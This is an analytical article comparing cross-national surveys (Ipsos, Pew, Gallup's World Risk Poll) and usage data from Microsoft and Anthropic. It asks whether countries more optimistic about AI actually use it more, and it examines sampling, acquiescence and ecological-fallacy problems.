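# Are people more optimistic about AI in countries that use it more? The cross-country survey evidence

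## What the Ipsos surveys asked and what they found, 2022 to 2026

In opinion polls, large majorities in China, Indonesia and Thailand expect more good than harm from products that use AI, while fewer than half of people in the United States, Britain and Canada do. The most widely circulated figures come from the AI Monitor, a poll that the market research company Ipsos runs in about 30 countries. Many people see these figures in the AI Index, a yearly collection of AI data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its chapter on public opinion redraws Ipsos's charts, usually with the previous year's data.

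Ipsos asked narrower questions than the headlines suggest, which affects whether those charts support the common reading of them. On that reading, people become more positive about AI by using it, so the enthusiastic countries must be the ones where AI is already part of ordinary life.

### The poll and its questions

Ipsos has run five waves of the survey. It did the interviews for the first in November and December 2021 and published the results in January 2022, so that wave is usually called the 2022 survey. It ran the second in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT launched, and has repeated the survey every year since.

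Ipsos conducts nearly all the interviews through online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys over the internet, though most interviews in India are face to face. Unlike a probability sample, a panel does not give every member of the population a known chance of selection. Ipsos corrects for part of this difference by giving some answers more weight than others so that the sample matches the census on basic demographics. In several middle-income countries, the panel still overrepresents city dwellers and the better educated.

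The national samples are modest. Ipsos (2025) interviewed 23,216 people in 30 countries, about 1,000 in each of the larger Western ones and about 500 in places such as Indonesia, Thailand and the Netherlands. Ipsos considers a poll of 1,000 accurate to within 3.5 percentage points and a poll of 500 to within 5. (A move from 39% to 42% is three percentage points.) Comparing two polls combines their uncertainties, so a change from one year to the next needs to be about 5 points in a large sample, or 7 in a small one, to exceed the combined uncertainty.

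Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the full question used in the first wave. Respondents saw a definition of AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence", and then a list of statements to agree or disagree with. One was "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". From here on, "optimism" means agreement with that statement, unless another question is named. Another statement was that such products and services "make me nervous". The first wave did not include the companion statement that they "make me excited", which Ipsos had added by 2023.

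Respondents can also decline to take a side. In the 2024 wave, 39% of Americans agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, 41% disagreed, and about a fifth did neither. In Britain, which usually appears among the sceptics, 46% agreed and only 31% disagreed. A low score on this item often reflects lukewarm opinion, and the 61% of Americans who did not agree were not all hostile to AI.

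### The 2024 result and what came after

The 2024 wave made the pattern widely known. Capstick (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, contrasted China (83%), Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%) with Canada (40%) and the United States (39%). Ipsos (2024) had published the same figures a year earlier in a table of 32 countries, with China at the top and the Netherlands at the bottom (36%). Gaps of 40 points are far too large for sampling error to explain. The countries also don't divide neatly into rich and poor, or East and West, since Singapore and South Korea were both at 66% and Japan was at 48%.

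The table follows the six countries over several waves.

| % agreeing | Benefits 2022 | Benefits 2024 | Benefits 2025 | Excited 2024 | Excited 2025 | Nervous 2024 | Nervous 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78 | 83 | about 87 | 80 | – | 34 | – |
| Indonesia | – | 80 | 85 | 76 | 80 | 48 | 43 |
| Thailand | – | 77 | 78 | 76 | 79 | 52 | 58 |
| Britain | 38 | 46 | 43 | 38 | 37 | 64 | 61 |
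| Canada | 32 | 40 | 40 | 37 | 31 | 63 | 64 |
| United States | 35 | 39 | 42 | 34 | 38 | 64 | 64 |

Indonesia and Thailand were not in the first wave, and China is absent from Ipsos's published tables for 2025. The 2025 figure for China, about 87%, is an estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a rise of nine points since 2022, when the figure was 78%.

The largest shift in the series was a rise in nervousness between the first wave and the second. According to Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous*, the share who said AI products made them nervous rose by 12 points on average. It rose in all 24 countries polled both times, which is hard to explain as noise. The increase was 24 points in Italy, 19 in France and 16 in Britain, but only 3 in Japan and 1 in South Africa. The timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT, though two waves 18 months apart can't separate its effect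 from everything else that happened in between.

Optimism mostly rose along with nervousness. Capstick found that the share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks went up in 18 of the 26 countries polled in both 2022 and 2024. Some of the biggest gains were in countries that had been among the most sceptical, with rises of ten points each in France and Germany and eight each in Britain and Canada. Optimism fell in six countries, including India, where it went from 71% to 62%. The gap between the most and least optimistic countries barely changed, because optimism rose in China too. China was 43 points above the United States in 2022 and 44 points above it in 2024.

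Some of these national trends are unreliable because the samples are small. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) singled out the Netherlands as the sceptical country that had become more positive by the largest margin, from 33% to 43% in a single wave. A year later the Dutch figure was 36%, the lowest of all 32 countries, and in 2025 it was 43% again. The Dutch seem unlikely to have changed their minds three times, and a reader who saw only one edition of the Index would have drawn a conclusion that depended on that year's sample.

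Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that the share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, the same as in the first wave. Excitement in Britain fell by eight points in one year, to 29%, compared with an average of 51% across 32 countries.

### Why the averages mislead

Reports on these surveys usually open with a "global" figure, which is a simple average of the national percentages, so Ireland counts for as much as India. Ipsos is open about this and doesn't claim that the figure describes the world's population. Comparing the averages of different years can mislead because the list of countries keeps changing, and adding an enthusiastic country raises the average even if nobody has changed their mind. Russia and Saudi Arabia took part only in the first wave, while Indonesia and Thailand joined in the second. China was in the first and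 third waves but not in the second or the published results of the fourth.

Comparing averages from different sets of countries sometimes distorts the result only slightly. The 2024 Index reported that nervousness rose 13 points after 2022, the difference between the two published averages (39% and 52%). Ipsos compared only the countries present in both waves and reported a rise of 12 points.

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but Ipsos's own average for 2025 is 56%. According to a footnote in the Index, Ipsos supplied Stanford with Chinese data for 2025 that may not appear in Ipsos's published reports, but adding China would explain only part of the gap. With China at 87%, the average over 31 countries is 57%. Even if every Chinese respondent had agreed with the statement, the average would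 be only 57.4%.

So the 59% must come from something else, perhaps a different way of averaging or a mistake. The Index's 2025 averages for excitement and nervousness are within a point of Ipsos's, which is about the difference that including China would make. The same chapter also seems to mix two sets of numbers. In one place it gives the rise in nervousness as two points, to 52%, and in another as three points, which is the change in Ipsos's published averages.

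All 30 countries in the 2025 tables had also taken part in 2024, so the two years can be compared fairly. Average optimism in these countries rose from 54.4% to 56.0%, or about a point and a half, compared with the four-point rise in the Index's headline. Nervousness rose by two points in the same countries, so the Index is right that both increased.

### Excited and nervous at once

Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness as separate items, so the same person could agree with both. In 2025, 79% of people in Thailand said AI products made them excited and 58% said AI products made them nervous. Because those figures add up to 137%, at least 37% of Thai respondents must have agreed with both. Britons were about as likely to be nervous (61%) but much less likely to be excited (37%).

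Japan is the reverse case. In the 2025 wave, only 29% of Japanese respondents were nervous, the lowest share in any country, and 46% were excited, below the average of 52%, so at least a quarter were neither. In India, the share of respondents who were nervous rose from 51% to 65% between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country, while the share who were excited rose from 63% to 65%.

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1, where one falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises, to 1, where both rise together in a perfectly straight line. Near 0, there is no straight-line relationship. Some charts give the square of *r* instead. In its first report, Ipsos plotted 28 countries by how many people claimed a good understanding of AI and how many trusted companies that use AI as much as they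 trusted other companies. The squared value was 0.343, so *r* was about 0.59. Trust tended to be higher in countries where more people claimed a good understanding, with plenty of exceptions. In India both shares were around 70%, while in the Netherlands 65% claimed a good understanding and only 38% had that trust.

Across the 30 countries in Ipsos's 2025 tables, the same calculation gives an *r* of about 0.96 between optimism and excitement. At the country level these are nearly the same measure, so a chart can show either one. Between excitement and nervousness, *r* is only about −0.14; it would be close to −1 if the two feelings were opposites. A country's level of excitement is almost no help in predicting its level of nervousness, although the English-speaking countries, which are low on excitement and high on nervousness, can make the two look like opposites.

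Which countries count as "optimistic about AI" therefore depends on the survey question. A ranking by nervousness would put Japan, South Korea and Poland among the least nervous countries, and Thailand and India among the more nervous. Asian countries are clearly more positive than Western ones about AI's benefits and more excited about it, but the regional difference in nervousness is much less clear.

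A correlation of this kind, across countries, does not directly show how the people in them differ. Even if countries with more AI users were more optimistic, users and non-users within each country could feel the same. Inferring differences between individuals from differences between group averages is known as the ecological fallacy, and the popular reading of the Ipsos charts is an example of it.

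That reading also depends on whether the respondent uses AI, which these three items do not measure. The closest statement on the list is that AI products and services "have profoundly changed my daily life" in the past three to five years. On average, 52% agreed with it in 2025. Someone who has never used a chatbot might agree because AI has affected their employer, and someone who uses one every day to tidy up emails might not.

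The items also don't mention catastrophe. Ipsos asks about "products and services", which suggests a phone or a bank's website more than a machine out of human control. Someone who thinks AI could end civilisation and someone who dreads automated customer service would both tick "nervous", and either could still agree that today's products do more good than harm.

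## How much of the gap comes from who was asked and how

Even a poll with little sampling error can mislead. Ipsos may reach an unusually enthusiastic part of the public in some countries. People in some countries may also agree more readily with any statement, and a different question might rank the countries differently.

### Who answers

Ipsos considers its samples in the United States, Britain and Canada representative of adults under 75, but says its samples in countries including China, Indonesia, Thailand and India are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Richer respondents tend to be more positive about AI in Ipsos's surveys, so a sample with too many of them will make the country look more optimistic than it is.

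Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) gives a rough idea of how much a survey overstates optimism when it reaches only people with internet access. Gallup interviewed probability samples totalling 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories for the foundation, a British safety charity. Of those with internet access, 44% thought AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, compared with 28% of those without. The figure for everyone was 39%, so a poll of only people with internet access would have been 5 points too high. Among people with no more than primary schooling, it would have been 9 points too high (43% instead of 34%). These estimates are rough because people without internet access live mostly in poorer countries, which may differ in other ways.

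The distortion could be much larger where many people have never heard of AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which 43% of Indonesians had heard or read nothing at all about AI, compared with 5% of Americans. Ipsos put Indonesian optimism at 85% that year. If that figure holds only for the 54% of Indonesians who had heard at least a little, and the rest would answer like the people without internet access in the World Risk Poll, national optimism would be about 59%. Indonesia's lead over the United States would then be 17 points instead of 43. These assumptions are deliberately severe, and the calculation mixes two questions asked four years apart. Still, sampling could plausibly explain anything from a small part of Indonesia's lead to more than half of it.

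Western online panels have a similar problem. In Greece, 52% of people who went online less often were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly. Members of a British online panel probably spend more time online than the average Briton, and weighting by age and education won't fully correct for that. Online panels may therefore raise optimism scores everywhere, but more in Indonesia than in Britain. Mixing methods can widen the gap further. In a 2025 survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed Americans through a probability panel and people in 20 other countries through ordinary online sources.

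### The habit of agreeing

Some people will agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and agree/disagree items like Ipsos's are prone to it. In *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research*, Anne-Wil Harzing (2006) compared 26 countries and found that acquiescence tended to be stronger in more collectivist and hierarchical societies. That would tend to raise the scores of China, Indonesia, Thailand and India relative to those of the English-speaking countries.

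Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Ipsos's optimism figures can't be directly corrected for this habit, because Ipsos doesn't also ask whether AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Its items on excitement and nervousness offer an indirect test, since people with this habit will agree with both. Ipsos (2026) found that 79% of people in India were excited about AI products and 63% were nervous, so at least 42% agreed with both statements.

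If all the Indians who agreed with both statements were just being agreeable, at most 37% of the sample would be genuinely excited. That is about the American level of excitement in 2025, so acquiescence could in principle explain India's entire lead. It probably explains much less, because mixed feelings about AI are common. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. Gallup asked participants whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many resisted choosing. One Indian participant reported being "70% hopeful and 30% worried".

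China's answers are much harder to explain by acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. In 2024, fewer than half as many people there said AI made them nervous as said it made them excited. If they had simply been agreeing with everything, the two numbers would have been nearly equal. Indonesia had a similar but weaker pattern in 2025.

Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share removes much of the effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, because anyone who agreed with both statements cancels out. The result is the share who were excited but not nervous minus the share who were nervous but not excited. In 2024 it was +46 points in China and −30 in the United States. In India it was +16 in 2026, so even there more people were only excited than only nervous.

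### Pew's different question

Pew asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Because these options were mutually exclusive, respondents could not agree with all of them.

Pew also sampled differently. Between January and April 2025 it surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, by telephone in 13 (including Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea), face to face in ten (including Indonesia, India and Brazil), and through a panel recruited by probability sampling in Australia. It surveyed 5,023 Americans in June, using the same kind of panel. Probability samples can still have low response rates. The American survey's cumulative rate was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out.

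In the median country, 34% of people were mainly concerned about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. Israel had the largest share who were mainly excited, at 29%. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and nearly as high in Brazil, at 48%. It was lowest in South Korea, at 16%, where 61% felt both equally.

Ipsos did its 2025 interviews at around the same time, so the two surveys can be compared. "Balance" is the positive share minus the negative share.

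| 2025, % | Ipsos: excited | Ipsos: nervous | Ipsos: balance | Pew: more excited | Pew: more concerned | Pew: balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80 | 43 | +37 | 14 | 32 | −18 |
| Japan | 46 | 29 | +17 | 16 | 28 | −12 |
| India | 65 | 65 | 0 | 16 | 19 | −3 |
| Britain | 37 | 61 | −24 | 13 | 39 | −26 |
| United States | 38 | 64 | −26 | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| Canada | 31 | 64 | −33 | 9 | 45 | −36 |

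Indonesia's lead over Britain falls from 61 points on Ipsos's balance to 8 on Pew's, and its lead over the United States falls from 63 to 22. Some narrowing is to be expected, because a person who is mostly excited and slightly worried might choose Pew's middle answer. But that wouldn't explain why Indonesia drops from first among these six countries to third, below India and Japan.

Sampling seems to explain much of the difference between the two surveys. Pew and Ipsos nearly agree on Britain and Canada, where Ipsos considers its panels representative, and on India, where both did most of their interviews face to face. In Indonesia, where Ipsos used an online panel that it describes as unrepresentative, the two balances are 55 points apart. The agreement on India may be partly chance, though, since Ipsos's balance there was +12 a year earlier and +16 a year later. Japan also fits the sampling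 explanation less well, because the balances differ by 29 points even though the country is wealthy and most people there are online.

India's lead over the United States is larger in Pew's survey than in Ipsos's, but only 16% of Indians in Pew's survey were mainly excited about AI. Another 19% were mainly concerned, and 26% gave no answer. India stands out for how few people were worried, and some of those who didn't answer may have had no view of AI.

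The Pew and Ipsos surveys have 22 countries in common, not including China and Thailand. Across those 22, excitement in Ipsos's 2026 survey has a correlation of only about 0.18 with the share mainly excited in Pew's, too weak to distinguish from no relationship with so few countries. Its correlation with the share mainly concerned is about −0.53. Countries with more excitement in Ipsos's survey tend to have fewer people who are mainly concerned in Pew's, but hardly more who are mainly excited.

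Brazil's position depends heavily on the survey. Public First, a British research firm, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. According to GZERO Media (2026), Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, and the United States and Canada were the most negative. In Pew's survey, however, Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans. North Americans were sceptical in both polls.

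### The World Risk Poll

Neither Pew nor Public First surveyed China, so the best check on the Chinese figures is the older World Risk Poll. In 2019 and 2021, it described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

In 2019, China already had the lowest share of people who expected AI to do mostly harm among 142 countries. The share was 9.4%, compared with 47.7% in the United States and 51.8% in France, according to Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot*. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) puts the share at 11% for East Asia as a whole and 49% for Latin America and the Caribbean.

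In 2021, 56% of people in China expected AI to mostly help and 13% expected it to mostly harm. In the United States, the figures were 32% and 34%. The share of Americans who expected mostly harm had fallen by about 14 points in two years while the worldwide share barely changed, so trends within a single country deserve little weight here.

China led the United States by 24 points on "mostly help", compared with 43 points on optimism in Ipsos's first wave, from the same year. Many people in both countries had no opinion. Among those who chose help or harm, 81% in China and 48% in the United States chose help, a lead of 33 points.

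Southeast Asia stood out much less. There, 33% expected AI to mostly help, the same share as in North America, though fewer expected harm (27% against 34%). Northern and Western Europeans were more hopeful, with 48% expecting it to mostly help. People in several of the poorest regions were the most pessimistic, and in East Africa 51% expected mostly harm. This is nearly the opposite of the common view that people in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones.

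These answers came before ChatGPT, and the question may have made people think of robots more than chatbots. In Gallup's test interviews four years later, people generally took "AI" to mean chatbots. An abstract definition about computers doing things that usually require human thinking also confused them. Ipsos used a definition close to that one in its first wave.

Our World in Data's (2023) dataset of World Risk Poll answers on AI, updated in May 2026, still ends in 2021, but Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll. It will first ask whether people have heard of AI, then ask only those who have about their attitudes. That should make the answers better informed, but it will exclude a much larger share of people in some countries than in others, which anyone comparing countries will need to take into account. Gallup has also replaced the choice between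 hopeful and worried with separate yes/no questions, which let people report both feelings but may bring back acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes.

### Are the optimistic countries calm about catastrophe?

There is very little evidence on this. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, has 161 questions on people's general feelings about AI, covering 37 countries. It has only 13 on concern about extinction or catastrophe and 12 on superintelligence and loss of control, with each set covering ten countries.

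Most of the other evidence comes from one country at a time. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of American registered voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction. In the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, students ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) last among possible causes of human extinction. This ranking doesn't show that the Chinese public is less worried about AI, because it covers only elite students, and polls in the United States and Britain also put AI well behind nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction.

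It is unknown whether Indonesians or Indians worry less than Americans about an AI catastrophe. Public First found that loss of human control over AI was among the most common fears across its 15 countries, but GZERO Media's report of the survey gives no breakdown by country. The World Risk Poll asked about machines that make their own decisions, and few people in China expected "mostly harm" from them, but that answer covers everything from lost jobs to human extinction.

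### What is left of the gap

China's lead over the United States holds up best. Between half and three-quarters of it remained when Gallup asked a probability sample a different question in 2021. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, doesn't explain why so few people in China say they are nervous. There is no comparable check on China from the years since ChatGPT was released.

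About a third of Indonesia's lead over the United States remains in Pew's survey, but only about an eighth of its lead over Britain. There is no similar check for Thailand specifically, and the 2021 figures for its region give little reason to expect Thais to be unusually hopeful. All of India's difference from the United States remains, but it reflects a lack of concern more than enthusiasm.

Americans and Canadians are among the most negative about AI in the Ipsos, Pew and Public First surveys. Britain is less clearly one of the sceptical countries, since 39% of Britons told Pew they were mainly concerned, only five points more than in the median country.

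## Whether the optimistic countries use AI more

Even if the difference in opinion is real, it supports the popular reading of the Ipsos charts only if people in the optimistic countries also use AI more. In surveys, people in most of the optimistic countries report more use than people in the sceptical ones, but Microsoft's estimates from software records put use in most of the optimistic countries well below use in the sceptical ones.

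### What people report

In September and October 2025, Ipsos surveyed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google about their use of AI and their attitudes toward it. Ipsos asked whether they had used generative AI in the past twelve months, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, video or audio. It also asked them to choose one of four answers ranging from "excited about the possibilities" to "concerned about the risks", with no neutral option.

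In India, 83% reported using generative AI and 69% were more excited than concerned. In Nigeria, the figures were 84% and 80%. Both figures were far lower in the United States (40% and 33%) and Japan (42% and 44%).

Across all 21 countries, the correlation between the two shares is about 0.87, calculated from the published percentages. Leaving out the United States, the only country with a probability panel, lowers it only to 0.84. By this measure the popular reading looks right, since countries where more people say they use AI also tend to have more people who are excited about it.

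However, the survey did not cover China, Indonesia or Thailand. The figures for use and excitement also come from the same respondents, so the skewed online samples in emerging economies probably inflate both, making the correlation stronger than it would be among whole populations.

### What software records show

Microsoft publishes regular estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Microsoft starts with people who use a Windows computer or tablet for at least 90 minutes a month and share diagnostic data. It works out what percentage of them visit AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek, then multiplies that by an estimate of how many working-age people have a computer or tablet. To add people who use AI on their phones, it assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers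 as web traffic does in general.

Suppose 40% of a country's Windows users visit AI services and half of its working-age people have a computer or tablet. Then 20% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones and computers carry equal amounts of web traffic, the method assumes that 20% use AI on a phone too. It also assumes the two habits are independent, so 4% (20% of 20%) do both. The estimate is 20 + 20 − 4, or 36%.

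The table compares the estimates in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the answers people gave Ipsos a few months earlier.

| % | Measured use, early 2026 (Microsoft) | Self-reported use, autumn 2025 (Ipsos) | More excited than concerned, autumn 2025 (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.4 | – | – |
| Indonesia | 14.1 | – | – |
| Thailand | 12.4 | – | – |
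| Britain | 42.2 | 56 | 45 |
| Canada | 37.3 | 52 | 34 |
| United States | 31.3 | 40 | 33 |
| India | 17.6 | 83 | 69 |
| Nigeria | 10.1 | 84 | 80 |
| Japan | 22.5 | 42 | 44 |
| Singapore | 63.4 | 71 | 56 |
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1 | 85 | 71 |

Measured use in Britain, Canada and the United States is roughly two to three times as high as in China, Indonesia and Thailand. Use changed little in the next quarter. It rose to 13.4% in Thailand, 64.3% in Singapore and 73.3% in the Emirates, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026), and to 33.0% in the United States, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

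Across the same 21 countries, excitement about AI has a correlation of 0.87 with self-reported use but −0.27 with Microsoft's early 2026 estimates of use. With so few countries, chance could easily produce a correlation as weak as −0.27. The result also depends heavily on individual countries. The correlation is −0.55 without the Emirates, which are near the top on both measures, and −0.11 without Nigeria, where Microsoft had too little data and used a regional average. All three correlations with Microsoft's estimates are negative, while the popular reading requires a positive one.

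One weakness of this comparison is that it compares the attitudes of online samples with AI use in whole populations. The Pew survey avoids that problem because it used probability samples, and its results show the same pattern for the six countries compared earlier. Of the six, Indonesia, India and Japan had the lowest measured AI use in the first half of 2025 and the smallest shares of people who were mainly concerned about AI.

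### Why the two measures disagree

The correlation between self-reported and measured use across the 21 countries is −0.02, so a country's rank on one doesn't help predict its rank on the other. Some difference in level is expected because Ipsos asked about any use in the past year, while Microsoft estimates use within a few months. The two figures are often fairly close in rich countries. In France, 51% of people reported using generative AI, and Microsoft estimated 48%. But reported use is almost five times the estimate in India and more than eight times in Nigeria.

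Ipsos's figure of 84% for Nigeria can't describe the whole adult population. Misra and colleagues estimated that 8.7% of working-age Nigerians used AI, or 22.2% of those with internet access, which implies that only about 39% were online. Even if access has spread since then, it is very unlikely that 84% of all Nigerian adults have used ChatGPT or anything like it. The same calculation for India gives about 71% online, also below the 83% who reported using AI, although access may be higher among adults than in the population as a whole. In both countries, Ipsos's figures are better read as describing people already comfortable online.

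Microsoft's estimates have the opposite weakness. Microsoft doesn't observe phone use directly, and many people in emerging economies go online only by phone. When phones account for an unusually large share of a country's web traffic for its region, Microsoft uses the regional average instead, which lowers the estimate. The method could also miss people who use an AI assistant inside a messaging app and never visit a chatbot's own site.

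These errors would have to be large to reverse the ranking. True use would need to be about 1.8 times Microsoft's estimate in India, 2.2 times in Indonesia and 2.5 times in Thailand just to match the American figure, assuming that one is right. Errors of that size are possible, but the method probably also understates use in parts of Europe, which has the opposite effect on the ranking. Most users there decline to share data, so Microsoft blends the national figure with the global average.

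Limited internet access explains part of the shortfall. Among the 15 countries with the lowest internet access for which Misra and colleagues had national estimates, an average of 23% of people online used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. But access doesn't explain the whole difference between optimistic and sceptical countries. In the first half of 2025, about 16% of Indonesians with internet access used AI, compared with 35% of Canadians.

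China's figure is the least certain of the six. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft has limited data there. Their list of tracked services includes DeepSeek and the chatbots of Baidu and Alibaba, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular in the country. They found that Chinese use had more than doubled to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, yet Microsoft's figure for early 2026 is 16.4%. The averages cover different periods, which may explain some of the drop. But China gained only 0.1 points in early 2026, the smallest rise of any economy in Microsoft's table. It seems more likely that the data are incomplete than that AI had almost stopped spreading in China. Chinese use could plausibly be as high as American use, but Microsoft's data are too limited to tell.

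### Use of a single chatbot

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has better records of how much people use its own product. Its usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. Canadians used Claude about eight times as much per person as Indonesians did.

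These scores broadly agree with Microsoft's ranking and not with the self-reports, but they cover only one product. People in Indonesia may prefer ChatGPT, and the index has no figure for China. It also measures the amount of use, not the number of users, so a small group of heavy users can raise a country's score.

Anthropic found that a 1% higher GDP per capita went with a 0.7% higher score. On that estimate, people in a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 60% more. Microsoft's data show a similar pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per capita and estimated AI use.

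Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, argues that a single worldwide figure for the link between income and AI use hides large differences. Strauss split Anthropic's 114 countries into three equal groups by income and found that 1% higher income went with 0.76% more use in the poorest group, 0.63% in the richest and only 0.44% in the middle one. A companion essay, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), says the link largely disappears among middle-income countries, where income explains only about 17% of the variation in use if the Seychelles, an extreme outlier, are excluded.

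"Evaporating" is too strong for a slope of 0.44. Income will also usually look less important in a comparison of countries with similar incomes, because smaller income differences can explain less of the variation in use. Strauss is right, though, that income alone is a poor guide to which middle-income countries use Claude most. Thailand and Brazil are in that group, while India and Indonesia are in the poorest group, where the link with income is strongest. The dispute is about why use varies between countries, and it doesn't change Indonesia's and India's low scores.

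### Whether using AI makes people more positive

Within the Google survey, people who use AI are much more positive about it than people who don't. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) reports that 86% of those who use AI a lot were more excited than concerned, compared with 69% of all users and 29% of non-users. Google takes this as evidence that familiarity creates optimism.

The same figures would appear if optimism led people to use AI. People who expect a chatbot to be useful are more likely to try it than people who distrust the technology. A survey that questions each person only once can't rule out this reverse causation. Microsoft cites positive attitudes in Thailand and Turkey as one reason for the growth of AI use there. A third possibility is that youth, education or a technical job makes people more likely both to use AI and to be excited about it.

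People who use AI also worry about it. In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they most wanted from it. The most common worries were AI's unreliability, raised by 27%, and its effect on jobs and the economy, raised by 22%. People often discover unreliability by using a chatbot, so experience can make them more concerned as well as more excited. The participants were all volunteers who already used Claude, so the interviews can't show how they compare with non-users.

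Even if using AI caused the whole difference in excitement between users and non-users, it wouldn't fully account for the differences between countries. Reported use is 43 points higher in India than in the United States, and users are 40 points more likely than non-users to be mainly excited. Multiplying the two predicts that the share of people who are mainly excited should be about 17 points higher in India, but the actual difference is 36. Counting heavy users separately raises the prediction to about 22 points, because 44% of Indians say they already use AI a lot, compared with 9% of Americans. Both predictions are probably too high, because users in the pooled data come disproportionately from enthusiastic countries, which widens the apparent difference between users and non-users.

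The relationship between AI use and optimism is much steeper across countries than across individuals, so inferring the individual relationship from the country one would be an ecological fallacy. Something other than personal use must make some countries more optimistic than others. For example, 64% of people in both South Korea and Spain reported using generative AI, but 65% of South Koreans were more excited than concerned, compared with 46% of Spaniards.

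Microsoft's estimates put AI use about 14 points lower in India than in the United States. Using them instead of the self-reports, we would predict that Indians are five or six points less excited about AI than Americans, but they are more excited.

Changes over time are also evidence against a strong effect of use on optimism. Across the 21 countries in Google's survey, reported use rose from 48% in 2024 to 62% in 2025. If new users had become as excited as existing users, the share of people who were more excited than concerned should have risen by five or six points. Instead it fell from 57% to 53%. People who took up AI in 2025 may have been less keen on it than those who started earlier, and opinion may have become more negative for reasons unrelated to use. Using AI could still make individuals somewhat more positive, but not by enough to offset the other causes of the decline.

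In Mexico, reported use rose by 23 points in one year, but Google describes enthusiasm there as sustained, not growing. In Britain, Microsoft's estimate of use rose from 36% in the first half of 2025 to 42% in early 2026, while excitement in Ipsos's yearly survey fell by eight points.

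## Economic position, trust and culture as explanations

If AI use accounts for only a small part of the difference between countries, the main possible explanations for the rest are what people expect AI to do for their economy, how far they trust the authorities to control it, their wider values, and how much they know about it. Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2025* (2025) also considered whether younger populations like AI more, and found that median age did not explain the pattern.

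### Expected economic gains

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) calls economic expectations perhaps the most convincing reason for the gap between countries. The countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those most convinced that it will help their economies. In 2026 Ipsos argued that the divide is between countries protecting the status quo and countries hoping to change it. That year 77% of people in China expected AI to make their economy better, compared with 24% in the United States and 14% in Canada.

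The belief that AI will help the economy may explain less than it seems to, because it is itself a favourable opinion of AI. Anyone who thinks AI has more benefits than drawbacks is likely to count economic growth among the benefits.

Optimism about AI differs from expecting it to improve the economy, though. In 2025, 40% of Canadians saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. If that share held in 2026, about two-thirds of those optimists did not expect AI to improve the economy. China's lead over the United States is also larger on the economic question (53 points) than on optimism (about 45). The economic answers therefore add information beyond general optimism, but they don't explain why people in China expect so much more.

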